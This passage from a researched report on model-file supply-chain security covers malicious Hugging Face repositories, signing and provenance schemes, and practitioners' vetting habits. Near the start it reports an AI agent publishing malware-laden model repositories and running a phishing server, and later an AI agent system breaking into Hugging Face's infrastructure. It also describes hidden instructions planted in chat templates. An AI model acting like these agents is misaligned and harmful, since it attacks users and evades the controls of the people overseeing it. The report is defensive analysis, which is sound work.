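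The payload ran by mistake on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after publication. It uploaded the agent's OpenAI access key, a database password and a list of the agent's tasks, which gave JFrog unusually direct evidence of who or what had made the files. The list showed that the agent was also running a phishing server, which imitates a legitimate service to collect people's passwords.

The account then created nine malformed repositories to probe how software loads a tokenizer. About five hours after the first upload, it published a second supposed language model. It had no weights and no pickle files for a pickle scanner to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its code searched for files and settings that suggest the attacker was targeting a specific platform for running models.

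Neither repository contained a working model, so neither could have received a benchmark score. An evaluation tool with remote code enabled would have run the payload before failing. A team could have avoided this by checking the file list, because a fine-tuned language model's repository should contain weights, and these had Python files but no weights.

JFrog's researchers caught the campaign the day it began, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. The places where the payload stored stolen data were empty when JFrog examined them, so the only known victim is the agent's own operator.

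### Popular fakes without a model

In October 2026, Pluto Security found 31 repositories from seven accounts that posed as small Qwen2 models and ran malicious Python code if the user allowed it; the repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*).

The most popular of them, with 28,412 downloads, contained no model and installed a cryptocurrency miner. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a similar but smaller case from March 2026, in which the supposed model was a 10.2 KB pickle file that opened a reverse shell. It stayed online for three days and was downloaded 108 times. Every scanner on the page had either reported no issue or not yet finished.

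These fakes are cruder than the tampered models that researchers build. An attacker who only needs someone to load a file does not have to preserve a model's accuracy, or even supply a model. Requiring a good benchmark score would have excluded all of these fakes, but someone would have had to load them to get the score. The easiest protection was to look at the files before loading them, since a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters cannot fit in 10 KB.

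A malicious repository can appear popular. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (May 2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, described an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that had reached the hub's list of trending repositories. It had more than 200,000 recorded downloads by the time HiddenLayer's researchers noticed it. The imitation copied almost all of the original's description. Its malicious code was in a script that users had to run themselves, and on Windows it downloaded a program that stole passwords and other data.

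According to Claw Times, HiddenLayer found that most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository appeared to be automatically generated, and that someone may have inflated the download count too. Users who took popularity as a sign of safety were relying on numbers the attacker could probably buy or fake.

### Harm to users and attacks nobody found

These download counts don't measure the number of victims, because one person can download a file several times, and a company that mirrors the hub may download it without anyone ever opening it. The headline of Düzgün's report gives a figure of more than 2,400 victims, but the text says the number of affected users may be lower than the number of downloads. The count for the five models rose by 379 between 27 and 28 November, after the report appeared. Some of those downloads may have come from other researchers collecting samples.

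In most cases, infection also required the user to allow remote code, start a script, paste a command or give an agent permission to run one. Nobody knows how many people did so with the GGUF models.

The evidence of harm is better for the fake Qwen2 repositories. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main cryptocurrency wallet had received about $5,000. Its researchers also saw nine machines, apparently in the same computing cluster, start mining at once and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. Someone was therefore running the malicious code, but one cannot tell from the $5,000 how many computers were involved or whether the attacker also stole data from them.

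Reports of malicious models also depend on what researchers look for. Many of these reports come from security companies, using tools designed to find particular kinds of attack. MalHug found malicious pickle models because it examined pickle files, and Düzgün found altered templates after building a tool to detect them. No case described here involves a backdoor in the weights, but the hub-wide scans did not check for one.

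Overlapping scans could provide a rough estimate of how much researchers have missed. Suppose two independent scans search the same repositories for the same kind of content. If they find n₁ and n₂ malicious files, with m files found by both, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

If one scan found 50 malicious files, another found 40, and 20 appeared in both lists, the estimated total would be 100, and the two scans together would have found 70 of them. This calculation doesn't work for MalHug and Düzgün's scan because they examined different formats more than two years apart. Even for suitable scans, the formula would underestimate the total if both tools tended to miss the same attacks.

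The figures for how long malicious models stayed online have a similar bias, because they cover only models that someone noticed. Hugging Face removed most of the models described here within a day of a report or within about a week of upload, but a malicious file that nobody has reported could have been available for years.

### Who owns Hugging Face, and how it screens files

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Taha (2026) reports in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* that Nvidia promised to keep the platform open and not to require developers to use its hardware. Nusca (2026) also described the purchase as a future event in *It's official*. Stokel-Walker wrote in November as if the purchase had already happened, but the announcement does not establish that the sale has closed.

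Nothing about the autumn's attacks suggests that screening has improved in the areas that mattered. Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners were active when the fake Qwen2 models appeared, but according to Antipov they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not recognise what the Python code did. HiddenLayer reports that in a separate incident, Hugging Face had also sent the files in an attacker's repositories to VirusTotal. This helps researchers study malware after an attack but does not stop a new payload that no antivirus engine recognises.

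Removing an account does not stop an attacker for long either. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the accounts behind the first fake Qwen2 models, and 19 more repositories appeared within days. One later version included a script that could break out of a container and take over the host server, so a container alone would not have protected someone testing it.

Attackers can also target Hugging Face's own systems. In July 2026, the company disclosed that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal databases and service credentials, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports. The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in the company's data-processing system. Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models. An attacker able to do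 so could alter a file under a trusted developer's name, and downloading only from well-known publishers would not protect users from that.

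## What signatures and build records prove about a model file

An intruder who alters a trusted developer's model on a hub cannot produce the developer's signature for the altered version, so anyone who checks the signature can detect the change. A build record describes the process and inputs that produced the file. Neither a signature nor a build record shows that the file is safe, but both let a user trust a particular person, company or build service instead of a web page.

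### How model signing works

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signature goes in a separate file, so it works with any model format. A Python library called model-signing implements the specification. By default it uses Sigstore, a public service for signing software, as follows:

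1. The library computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It creates a private key and a matching public key for this one signature. The publisher logs in to an existing account, for example with Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. The certificate typically expires after ten minutes.
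4. The library signs the manifest with the private key, which nobody needs again.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's public log, which returns proof of the new entry.
6. It saves the results in a file called a bundle, which the publisher uploads with the model.
7. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, certificate and log proof, then hashes the files again and compares them with the manifest.

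| Part of the bundle | Content | What a user can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | File names and hashes | Whether any listed file has changed |
| Envelope | The statement and the signature over it | Whether the list has changed |
| Verification material | A certificate or public key and, with Sigstore, the log proof | Which account signed, and whether the log has an entry |

The user must also tell the software which account should have signed the file. Anyone can open an account and sign a file, so software that accepted every valid signature would also accept an attacker's.

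Signing costs little. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, split large files into chunks of 1 GB, hashed these in parallel and then hashed the list of results:

h = H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

Here C₁ to Cₙ are the chunks, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the results end to end. On a powerful server, hashing and signing the 48 GB repository of Gemma 7B took 2.2 seconds. The 2.3 TB repository of Llama 3.1 405B took 32 minutes, almost all of it for hashing, because the files were too large for the server's memory.

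The signature protects only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the templates and configuration, which lets an attacker change them. Signing and checking the whole release prevents this. The user's software should also reject any file not listed in the manifest, since an attacker might add a Python script to a folder without changing the signed files.

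The checking software can fail as well. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 of the library's command-line tool fixed a bug that made it report success even when verification failed. A company that automated its checks with version 1.0 could have accepted altered models without warning.

### What the public log adds

Sigstore's log only accepts additions. It arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash remains at the top. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the log supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the user's software recomputes the top hash. With a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 hashes.

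The log makes it harder for an attacker to give one victim a special version of a model, which Google (2025) calls a split-view attack. If users require a log entry, the attacker has to log the special version too, and the real developer can see the entry. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare this with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs created after intruders broke into the certificate company DigiNotar in 2011. Website owners use those logs to look for certificates they never requested.

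Neither system prevents the first false entry. A developer has to watch the log for signatures the organisation did not authorise, including any made by a rogue employee. If nobody watches, the attacker's model will keep passing users' checks, because its signature has a valid log entry.

An organisation can also sign with its own long-lived key, without Sigstore. It then has to keep that key secret for years, because anyone who steals it can sign files in the organisation's name.

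### Pinning the hash of a vetted file

A hash can protect a team even if the publisher signs nothing. Suppose a team downloads a GGUF model, reads its chat template, finds nothing wrong and records the SHA-256 hash. The publisher then replaces the template, as an attacker did with two GGUF models in November 2026. The new file has a different hash even if only one letter has changed, so the team's software won't load it. To get past this check by trial and error, an attacker would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a malicious file with the same hash as the vetted one.

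Pinning a download to a commit is weaker than pinning it to a hash because, with a commit, the team relies on the hub to return the right files. If the team computes the hash itself, it can check each download against that hash even if an intruder controls the hub. But if the team's review missed a trojan after the last tensor, every later copy with the same hash will contain it too.

Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, proposes combining hash pins with signatures in KServe, software for running models on groups of servers. The proposal was still under review in July 2026. If KServe checked only for a valid signature, an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older version with a known flaw, or another model by the same publisher. Both would pass because the publisher signed them. Kliukovkin therefore wants the software to check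 the model's name and version as well, but leaves open how it should recognise an outdated release. A hash pin prevents both substitutions.

The proposal has a strict mode that refuses to start the model if the check fails for any reason, including a missing signature. Rejecting unsigned files matters because someone who can alter a file in storage can usually delete its signature too. The attacker could still stop the model from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. A milder mode only warns, and is meant for organisations still introducing signatures.

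In Kliukovkin's test, hashing a 140 GB model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the server had to read the whole file again. It is best to check the hash just before loading, since another program with access to the disk could change the files between an earlier check and loading.

### Build provenance and its levels

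A signature on a finished file doesn't show what happened before the signing. The Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) specification covers that earlier stage through build provenance, a signed statement of who built a file, by what process and from what inputs. SLSA (2025) announced the current version, 1.2, in November 2025.

For a model conversion, the statement would contain the hash of the new file, the name of the service that ran the conversion, the script and settings it used, and the hashes of the original weights. The specification grades how well the build service protects this information.

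| Build level | Main requirement | How someone could falsify the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists | Write false information |
| 2 | A hosted service generates and signs the provenance | Tamper with the service during the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds and keeps its signing key away from their scripts | Exploit a serious flaw in the service |

These levels describe protection against tampering, not the quality of the model. A service can accurately record that it ran a malicious script. SLSA's *Tracks* explains that users have to know what provenance to expect and compare the actual record with it.

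Version 1.2 added a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage source code. Two more tracks are still drafts. One covers the computers that run the builds, and the other asks organisations to record, control and screen the outside software they bring in. A company could keep the same kind of record for every model it downloads.

A model's bill of materials lists its components, which can include datasets, base models and software libraries. When researchers discover a flaw in a library, a company can search its bills of materials for affected models. In a proposal for attesting the whole life of a model, Sharif points out that the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. A producer can sign the list, but the signature only shows who made it, not whether it is complete.

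| Record | Question a user can answer with it |
|---|---|
| Hash pin | Is this the file we vetted? |
| Model signature | Which account signed these files, and have they changed since? |
| SLSA provenance | Who built the file, how, and from which inputs? |
| Bill of materials | Which components did the producer list? |

These records can accumulate as a model moves from its developer to a hub and then to a company. ralphbean argues in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that the model signature should not cover the other records, since adding a new scan result could then invalidate the signature. But this means someone could remove a record without breaking the signature, so a user who needs a particular record should require it explicitly.

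### What carries over to models

In 2023, Google proposed treating model training as a build and training data as a dependency. The comparison works well for the basic questions of who trained a model, with what code and from what data. Google saw no need for a special version of SLSA, but said the specification needed better ways to describe datasets and pretrained models. It recommended existing hosted build services only for training that did not require GPUs or TPUs, the specialised chips used to train large models.

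A large training run can also last for weeks and restart many times from saved checkpoints. Its provenance has to link many separate jobs, and an attacker who alters a checkpoint between two of them could change the final model. An insider could also interfere with training. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports that ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for doing so.

An outsider can often check the build record of ordinary software by repeating the build. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of the packages in one Debian release give identical files when rebuilt. Training rarely allows such a check. Chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and because computers round after each addition, the order slightly affects the total. Even someone with the same data and enough computing power would probably get different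 weights.

Many developers also cannot publish their training data, because it is too large, private or commercially sensitive. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that such developers instead publish a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of the dataset without revealing them. A developer could later prove that a document was or was not in the committed set. Such a proof would not by itself show that the developer trained the model on that set. Proofs of training exist for some models, but in 2025 no one had shown that a proof system could handle large models with a reasonable amount of computation.

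Fine-tuning or converting a model produces new files with new hashes, so the original signature no longer applies. Users may also combine a base model with separate adapters and prompt templates at runtime, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes, so there may be no single finished file to sign. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends linking each new signature to those on the earlier models, but the chain ends when someone changes the model without signing the result.

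### A stranger's conversion with an altered template

Suppose a developer releases a model in Safetensors format and signs the whole folder, including the chat template. A stranger converts the model to GGUF, adds hidden instructions to the template, signs the new file and publishes it.

A valid signature from the stranger proves that someone with access to the stranger's account signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature covers the hidden instructions as well as the weights. It doesn't prove that the weights came from the developer or that the template is the original.

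The user then looks for a link to the developer and finds none. The GGUF file is not in the developer's manifest, so the developer has not vouched for it. Most honest conversions by volunteers are also missing from developers' manifests, so this is not a sign of tampering, but using the file means trusting the stranger.

A build attestation would narrow the gap. If a Level 3 service had run the conversion, its record would contain the hash of the input weights, and the user could look for that hash in the developer's signed manifest. The stranger could have altered the template in two main ways:

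- The stranger supplied a different template as an input. If the record lists it, its hash will not match the developer's.
- A script changed the template during the conversion. The record identifies the script, but someone has to read it to notice the change.

SLSA requires only a best effort to list every input, so a script might fetch a template that the record omits. At Level 1, the stranger could write a false record. For this attack, extracting and comparing both templates is quicker and more reliable than studying the attestation. The attestation is more useful for the weights, which nobody can check by reading.

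### Repeating a conversion to check it

Someone could also repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found that no publisher had recorded enough information for this. For 148 repositories, the original weights and any calibration data seemed to be available, but no publisher had recorded the full build environment, including the compiler and its settings. GGUF has no field for this information.

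The missing details matter because the same conversion can give different results on different computers. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The difference is tiny, but it can change how the conversion program rounds a group of weights.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by one publisher. They reproduced one using only the model cards. They reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor when they also read each tensor's number type from the published file and controlled the rounding setting. Setting the compiler to round the same way everywhere raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%, which was within the margin of error. Converters could therefore adopt the setting with almost no loss of quality.

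The calibration data were harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recalculated one publisher's calibration file from the same text, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. Using their version instead of the publisher's changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Anyone who converts a model and wants others to be able to check the result therefore has to publish the original calibration file as well as the text used to calculate it.

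These comparisons covered only the tensors. They left out the metadata, which includes the chat template and details the conversion program writes, such as local file paths. In the example above, repeating the conversion could confirm the stranger's weights but miss the hidden instructions. Liu and Tsai recommend that converters sign a manifest of everything they used, including the template.

If an approximate match were accepted, an attacker could make nearly 2 million small, evenly spread changes to a model with 1.1 billion weights in the tested format, and they could pass as harmless rounding differences. A few well-chosen changes could do more. Liu and Tsai changed the model's next word in two of three tests by editing the numbers for a single token, and none of their statistical checks detected it. An exact comparison would have caught every such edit, but it would not catch a source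 model designed to misbehave only after quantisation, because an untampered conversion reproduces the attack.

### The case for provenance and the main objection

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that attackers already exploit the supply chain for open models, so protections are urgent. They doubt that technical measures can prevent malware or stolen passwords, which security experts have failed to eliminate elsewhere. They aim instead to make tampering detectable and publishers accountable. To the objections that the tools are still changing too quickly and that any solution would add too much overhead, they respond that hubs could introduce signing without changes to the machine-learning frameworks and that the measured overhead is low.

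CoSAI describes signing as a system of claims, each of which ends "as attested by identity A". Consumers decide which identities to trust, and can stop trusting one that makes a false claim. A claim can be about a file's hash, how the file was made, or another property, such as its benchmark score. Signing a benchmark score makes it harder to fake in someone else's name, but doesn't make it better evidence of whether the file contains hidden code.

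CoSAI sometimes overstates the benefits of signing. It says signing completely eliminates the risk that a malicious or compromised hub could alter a model. This is true only if users check the signature and the hub cannot sign in the publisher's name. It also says signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence, but a signature could equally help prove that a producer released a harmful file.

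The main objection to relying on signatures is that a signed file can still be malicious. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose customers installed backdoored updates in 2020. The updates had a valid signature because the attackers had inserted their code before the company signed them. An attacker with no access to a trusted company can also sign a malicious model with a newly created account.

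Pearcy replies that signing and scanning serve different purposes, since a signature shows that the file a company runs is the one it scanned. Pearcy writes for HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner and helped develop the signing standard, but the argument does not depend on its product. Build provenance would help with some attacks like the one on SolarWinds, if the attackers did not control the service that produced the build record.

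The reply is weaker for altered weights, because no scanner can reliably rule out a backdoor in them. Provenance may be the best evidence available for such files, and its value depends on how far the user trusts the developer. Google said in 2023 that signatures would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, since the model would either fail the check or be traceable to the attacker. The claim that it would fail the check is convincing if users know EleutherAI's real signing identity. The claim about tracing the attacker is less convincing, because a disposable account may not reveal who created it.

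### Who signs models

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. According to CoSAI, every model it has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 has had an OMS signature. Users can therefore treat a missing signature on a recent NVIDIA model from that catalogue as a warning. A missing signature is not yet a useful warning on hubs where most honest publishers do not sign.

Kaggle, Google's model hub, seems to have adopted signing only experimentally. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) first states that its developers integrated signing into Kaggle, but then describes a prototype. In that prototype, the hub confirmed the uploader's identity and signed the model automatically during the upload. This is convenient, but someone who took over the uploader's account could also get a malicious model signed. An intruder who controlled the hub's identity system might be able to sign for any publisher,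 although the public log would show the false signatures.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits with keys they manage themselves. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2024, that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of Hugging Face models. One of them, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), compared Hugging Face with hubs for other software. Both studies predate the OMS format, so they do not show how many publishers use it. In the discussion *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean noted that Hugging Face did not sign the models it received and that the OMS developers hoped to change this.

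Experience with other software suggests that few publishers sign their files when signing is optional and they must manage their own keys. The Python Package Index dropped support for one kind of signature in 2023 because few people used it and many of the signatures could not be verified. Maven Central, a hub for Java software, requires signatures, so its publishers provide them. Signing files automatically during upload could also make signatures common, without requiring publishers to manage keys.

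For a signature to protect a developer, the developer's code must also verify it. Red Hat's *Release Notes* announced tools for signing models and for validating them on a company's servers.

### The move to post-quantum cryptography

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that in December 2026 US officials urged a faster move to post-quantum methods, which are meant to resist quantum computers, because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The details are secret, so it is unclear whether the discoveries concern Sigstore's default signature type, ECDSA with the P-256 curve.

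A sufficiently large quantum computer would break that type in any case, because it could calculate a private key from the public key in a certificate and then forge signatures. The specification allows several kinds of keys and certificates, so publishers may be able to keep the same bundle format when they change algorithms. Sigstore would also have to replace the signatures that protect its certificates and log.

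Hashes are much less vulnerable to quantum computers than signatures are. With the best known quantum search, finding a malicious file that matches a given SHA-256 hash would still take around 2¹²⁸ steps, so a team that has pinned the hashes of its vetted models can keep using them during the move to post-quantum signatures. Once an older signature algorithm is broken, attackers can forge signatures that pass verification. Publishers who expect a model to be used for many years should sign it again with a post-quantum algorithm before that happens.

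## What ML practitioners know and do about file security

Signatures, scanners and restricted loaders protect a team only if someone uses them and understands the results. That person is often a machine-learning (ML) practitioner who chose the model for its performance. Small surveys suggest that most practitioners know loading a model can run code, but that many trust a setting or a hub to prevent it. The code that practitioners publish rarely shows any check of the file.

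### How a setting's name affects confidence

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed practitioners about loading shared models. They recruited people through social media and by contacting professionals in universities and companies, without telling them the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 33 worked mainly in ML or artificial intelligence, nine in cybersecurity and 11 in related fields such as data science.

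Each respondent read four short Python scripts that load a model, rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10, and gave reasons for any discomfort. The scripts used Keras or PyTorch, with a protective setting either on or off.

| Script | Mean comfort | People concerned about code execution, out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode` off | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, `safe_mode` on | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 |
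| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 |

Some of the added comfort is reasonable, because both settings block real attacks. But researchers have built files that run code even with `safe_mode` on, a risk that only eight people still worried about.

With the settings off, both scripts could let a malicious file run any code, but 44 people worried about this in the Keras script and only 28 in the PyTorch one. The names may explain much of the difference. Turning off `safe_mode` sounds risky, while `weights_only` sounds like a choice about what to load. Turning on `weights_only` also reassured people less than turning on `safe_mode` did. Digregorio and colleagues suggest this is because users then have to get the model's code separately, which may have looked like another risk.

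Four of the nine security specialists still worried about code execution with `safe_mode` on, compared with four of the other 44 respondents. If a security background made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

Thirty-nine of the 53 also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face. That confidence is risky when the hub labels a file "Safe" even though none of its scanners supports the format.

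The sample is too small and self-selected to represent ML practitioners in general, and Digregorio and colleagues call the findings indicative. Their statistical tests show that chance is unlikely to explain the changes in comfort among these respondents, but the tests cannot correct for self-selection. A questionnaire rating also does not show what someone would do with a real file.

### Adopting Safetensors

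Publishing weights in Safetensors protects users without requiring them to know much about security. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, followed 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that predated the format and were updated in 2024. Of the 4,889 changes to model files, 418 added a Safetensors file. In almost 96% of those cases, the developer had accepted a converted copy from Hugging Face's automatic tool. Nearly all the repositories that gained a converted copy also kept the old PyTorch file.

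Most developers did not respond to the tool. Of 43,596 conversion requests across the hub, 13.9% led to a converted file in the repository and 83.5% remained open. Casey and colleagues see this as a sign that developers may not trust the tool or the format. But anyone can request a conversion of any public model, so many requests probably went to people who no longer maintained their repositories. The share of requests accepted also rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

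Only 27 requests had comments from at least two people. The commenters' main concern was whether the converted model still worked, and some reported corrupted files or worse performance. One developer valued Safetensors more for its faster loading than for its protection.

Casey and colleagues also analysed 418 posts and code changes from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. Some developers discussed the dangers of pickle, but many only wanted to load, save or convert a file, or to fix an error. The researchers searched for the word "safetensors", so the sample leaves out anyone who had never heard of the format. The sample still shows that a safer format can spread partly for reasons unrelated to security.

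### Confusion about remote code

The `trust_remote_code` setting has a more explicit name than `weights_only`, but people misunderstand it too. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 600 online discussions of this setting and its PyTorch Hub equivalent. Many users believed that it only let the library load metadata. Others confused it with pinning a model to a particular version. Some understood that it ran code but did not know which files would run or whether they were isolated from the rest of the computer.

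These discussions cannot show how common each mistake is, because people tend to post when something has gone wrong. The two researchers who selected the posts also agreed only moderately on which were relevant.

Other developers refused to turn the setting on, and some leaderboards and evaluations prohibited it. To get around this, developers copied repositories, edited the model's files or changed the library. These workarounds can improve security if developers read the code first. Otherwise, developers may be running the same code without the warning.

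Developers often discuss security, even if their understanding is uneven. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2025), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, used a trained classifier to find about 313,000 security-related discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub. In the sample of 753 they read, unsafe loading and incompatible software versions were among the most frequent problems. Developers often had no concrete solution for problems with the models themselves. The 313,000 figure is approximate because they tested the classifier on only 100 posts, 18 of them about security.

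### Interviews with people in industry

Earlier interviews found little expertise in ML security. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these studies. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most of their ML engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure ML systems. Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 practitioners, who had little awareness of security and privacy threats and prioritised making systems work. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and identified a lack of exposure to such attacks and the related tools as a key obstacle.

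These studies are now mainly of historical interest. They came before most of the attacks on model files described above. They also dealt mainly with adversarial machine learning, which includes attacks such as poisoning training data, and a practitioner can know a lot about those attacks without ever having opened a pickle listing.

Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals about adversarial machine learning, recruiting them through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni network. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in ML had no statistically significant effect on concern.

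The contrast between the two backgrounds is weaker than it sounds. Ten of the 12 people had worked in ML, leaving only two for comparison. The p-values for work experience were 0.035 for security and 0.056 for ML, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. The result agrees with the split between security specialists and others in the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, but both studies included very few security specialists.

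Security professionals also find it hard to decide which models to trust. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) summarises an industry meeting in September 2024, where one participant described verifying a downloaded model's author and integrity as an open problem. A common signing format appeared in 2025, but *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten practitioners from eight organisations at a later meeting still had difficulty choosing trustworthy models. Their teams often relied on company agreements and internal checks.

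### What public code shows

Code provides evidence of what developers do, whatever they say in a survey. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied how developers use Hugging Face models that a scanner has flagged:

1. They took the names of 16,977 flagged models from a public database run by the security company Protect AI.
2. They searched GitHub for those exact names.
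3. For closer study, they selected Python files that were not tests, which left 1,156 files from 817 repositories.
4. They turned each file into a graph that shows how the model's name moves through the program, for example from a variable into a function that loads the model.
5. They used an algorithm to find structures that recurred across the graphs, then grouped these into four patterns.

The search found 3,757 of the flagged models, in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. The other 78% did not appear in any code it covered.

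In the first pattern, the program passes the model's name directly to a function that downloads or loads the model. In the others, the name first goes through a variable or another function, or a condition determines whether the program uses it. These conditions serve ordinary purposes, such as choosing between models or checking whether a copy is already on the computer. None of the patterns includes a check of the file's hash, origin or contents.

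That is good evidence that such checks are uncommon in public code, but not that nobody makes them. The algorithm looked for frequent structures, so it could have missed a check that only a few developers used. The researchers also removed most text values from the graphs, so a commit hash passed to a loading function would probably have disappeared. A company might also inspect a model before copying it to an internal server, and the code that loads the model would not show this.

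#### Flagged models are not necessarily malicious

The database lists models with a suspected security issue, and Nguyen and colleagues relied on its labels, though they acknowledge that automatic labels can be unreliable. The flagged model mentioned most often in code was a tiny test model from Hugging Face, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories. Another was a version of YOLO in Ultralytics' own repository. Both are much more likely to have triggered a warning about what their files could do than to contain an attack. The 21,313 mentions are therefore not all uses of malware, and a mention does not prove that the program loaded the model.

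Nguyen and colleagues also examined 554 places where code loaded a flagged model, and judged that 553 met the conditions for the flagged problem. This probably overstates the danger for up-to-date software. They counted a call as unsafe if it left out a protective setting, but recent versions of PyTorch turn on `weights_only` by default, and Keras does the same with `safe_mode`. The 48 Transformers calls that explicitly allowed remote code are a clearer sign of risk.

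Developers also build on flagged models. A text classifier flagged for its pickle file appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and was the base for 24 fine-tuned models, only four of which had moved to Safetensors. Even if the original file is harmless, many people have to decide what the same warning means.

### What it takes to clear one harmless model

Kellas and colleagues show how much work such a decision can involve. Their example is `ner-english-fast`, a model with over a million downloads that finds names in English text. It uses functions that PyTorch's restricted loader doesn't allow, so Flair, the library that loads it, turns the restriction off. Hugging Face's pickle scanner flagged some of the file's imports as suspicious.

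To resolve the warning, the researchers reviewed the operations in the file and identified what it would do when loaded. They then read Flair's source code and found that an ordinary Flair model needed those operations. The model was harmless, but Kellas and colleagues consider this process too much work for every user to repeat for every model. A user without their expertise might have rejected a good model because of the warning, or trusted it because it had a million downloads.

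Benchmark evaluation centres on choosing tests and comparing scores, which requires different knowledge from reviewing files. The table pairs each file review task with the most similar part of an evaluation.

| Task in a file review | What the reviewer needs to know | Most similar task in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a list of instructions | How each instruction affects later ones | Reading individual answers |
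| Recognising unusual imports | What the library's models normally need | Knowing what score to expect |
| Judging an ambiguous warning | What a function would do with the arguments in this file | Deciding whether a gap in scores is due to chance |
| Isolating a test | How containers, networks and credentials work | Keeping test conditions the same |
| Verifying a signature | Who should have signed, and which files the signature covers | Checking the model's name and version |

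Some model evaluation skills are useful for inspecting files. An evaluator who understands false-positive rates can see why most alarms about a rare attack will be false, and comparing a file with a normal example resembles comparing a model with a baseline. Evaluation experience helps least with judging a warning, because there is no formula for whether a Flair model should call a particular function, as there is for the standard error of a score.

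Tools can make that judgement easier. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes ModelShield, which monitors a model as it runs and links each action on the computer to the operation that caused it. ModelShield raised no false alarms on PickleBall's collection of models, but it missed payloads that did not run or did nothing harmful during the test.

Reading a model's Python files may be manageable. The five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied had 128,487 Python files in about 46,000 repositories with custom code, or fewer than three per repository on average. Only about half of the files could run during loading. A general code checker is a poor substitute for reading them. On Hugging Face, 78% of the findings from the checker Bandit concerned `assert` statements, which programmers routinely use to test their assumptions.

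No published study appears to have directly tested how well ML teams vet model files. The surveys measured opinions and the code studies looked for visible checks, so the skills gap is an inference from the tasks involved and a few small samples. To measure it, researchers could give ML engineers and security staff the same mix of harmless and malicious files, with and without scanner reports, and record their errors and time.

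### Language models as assistants

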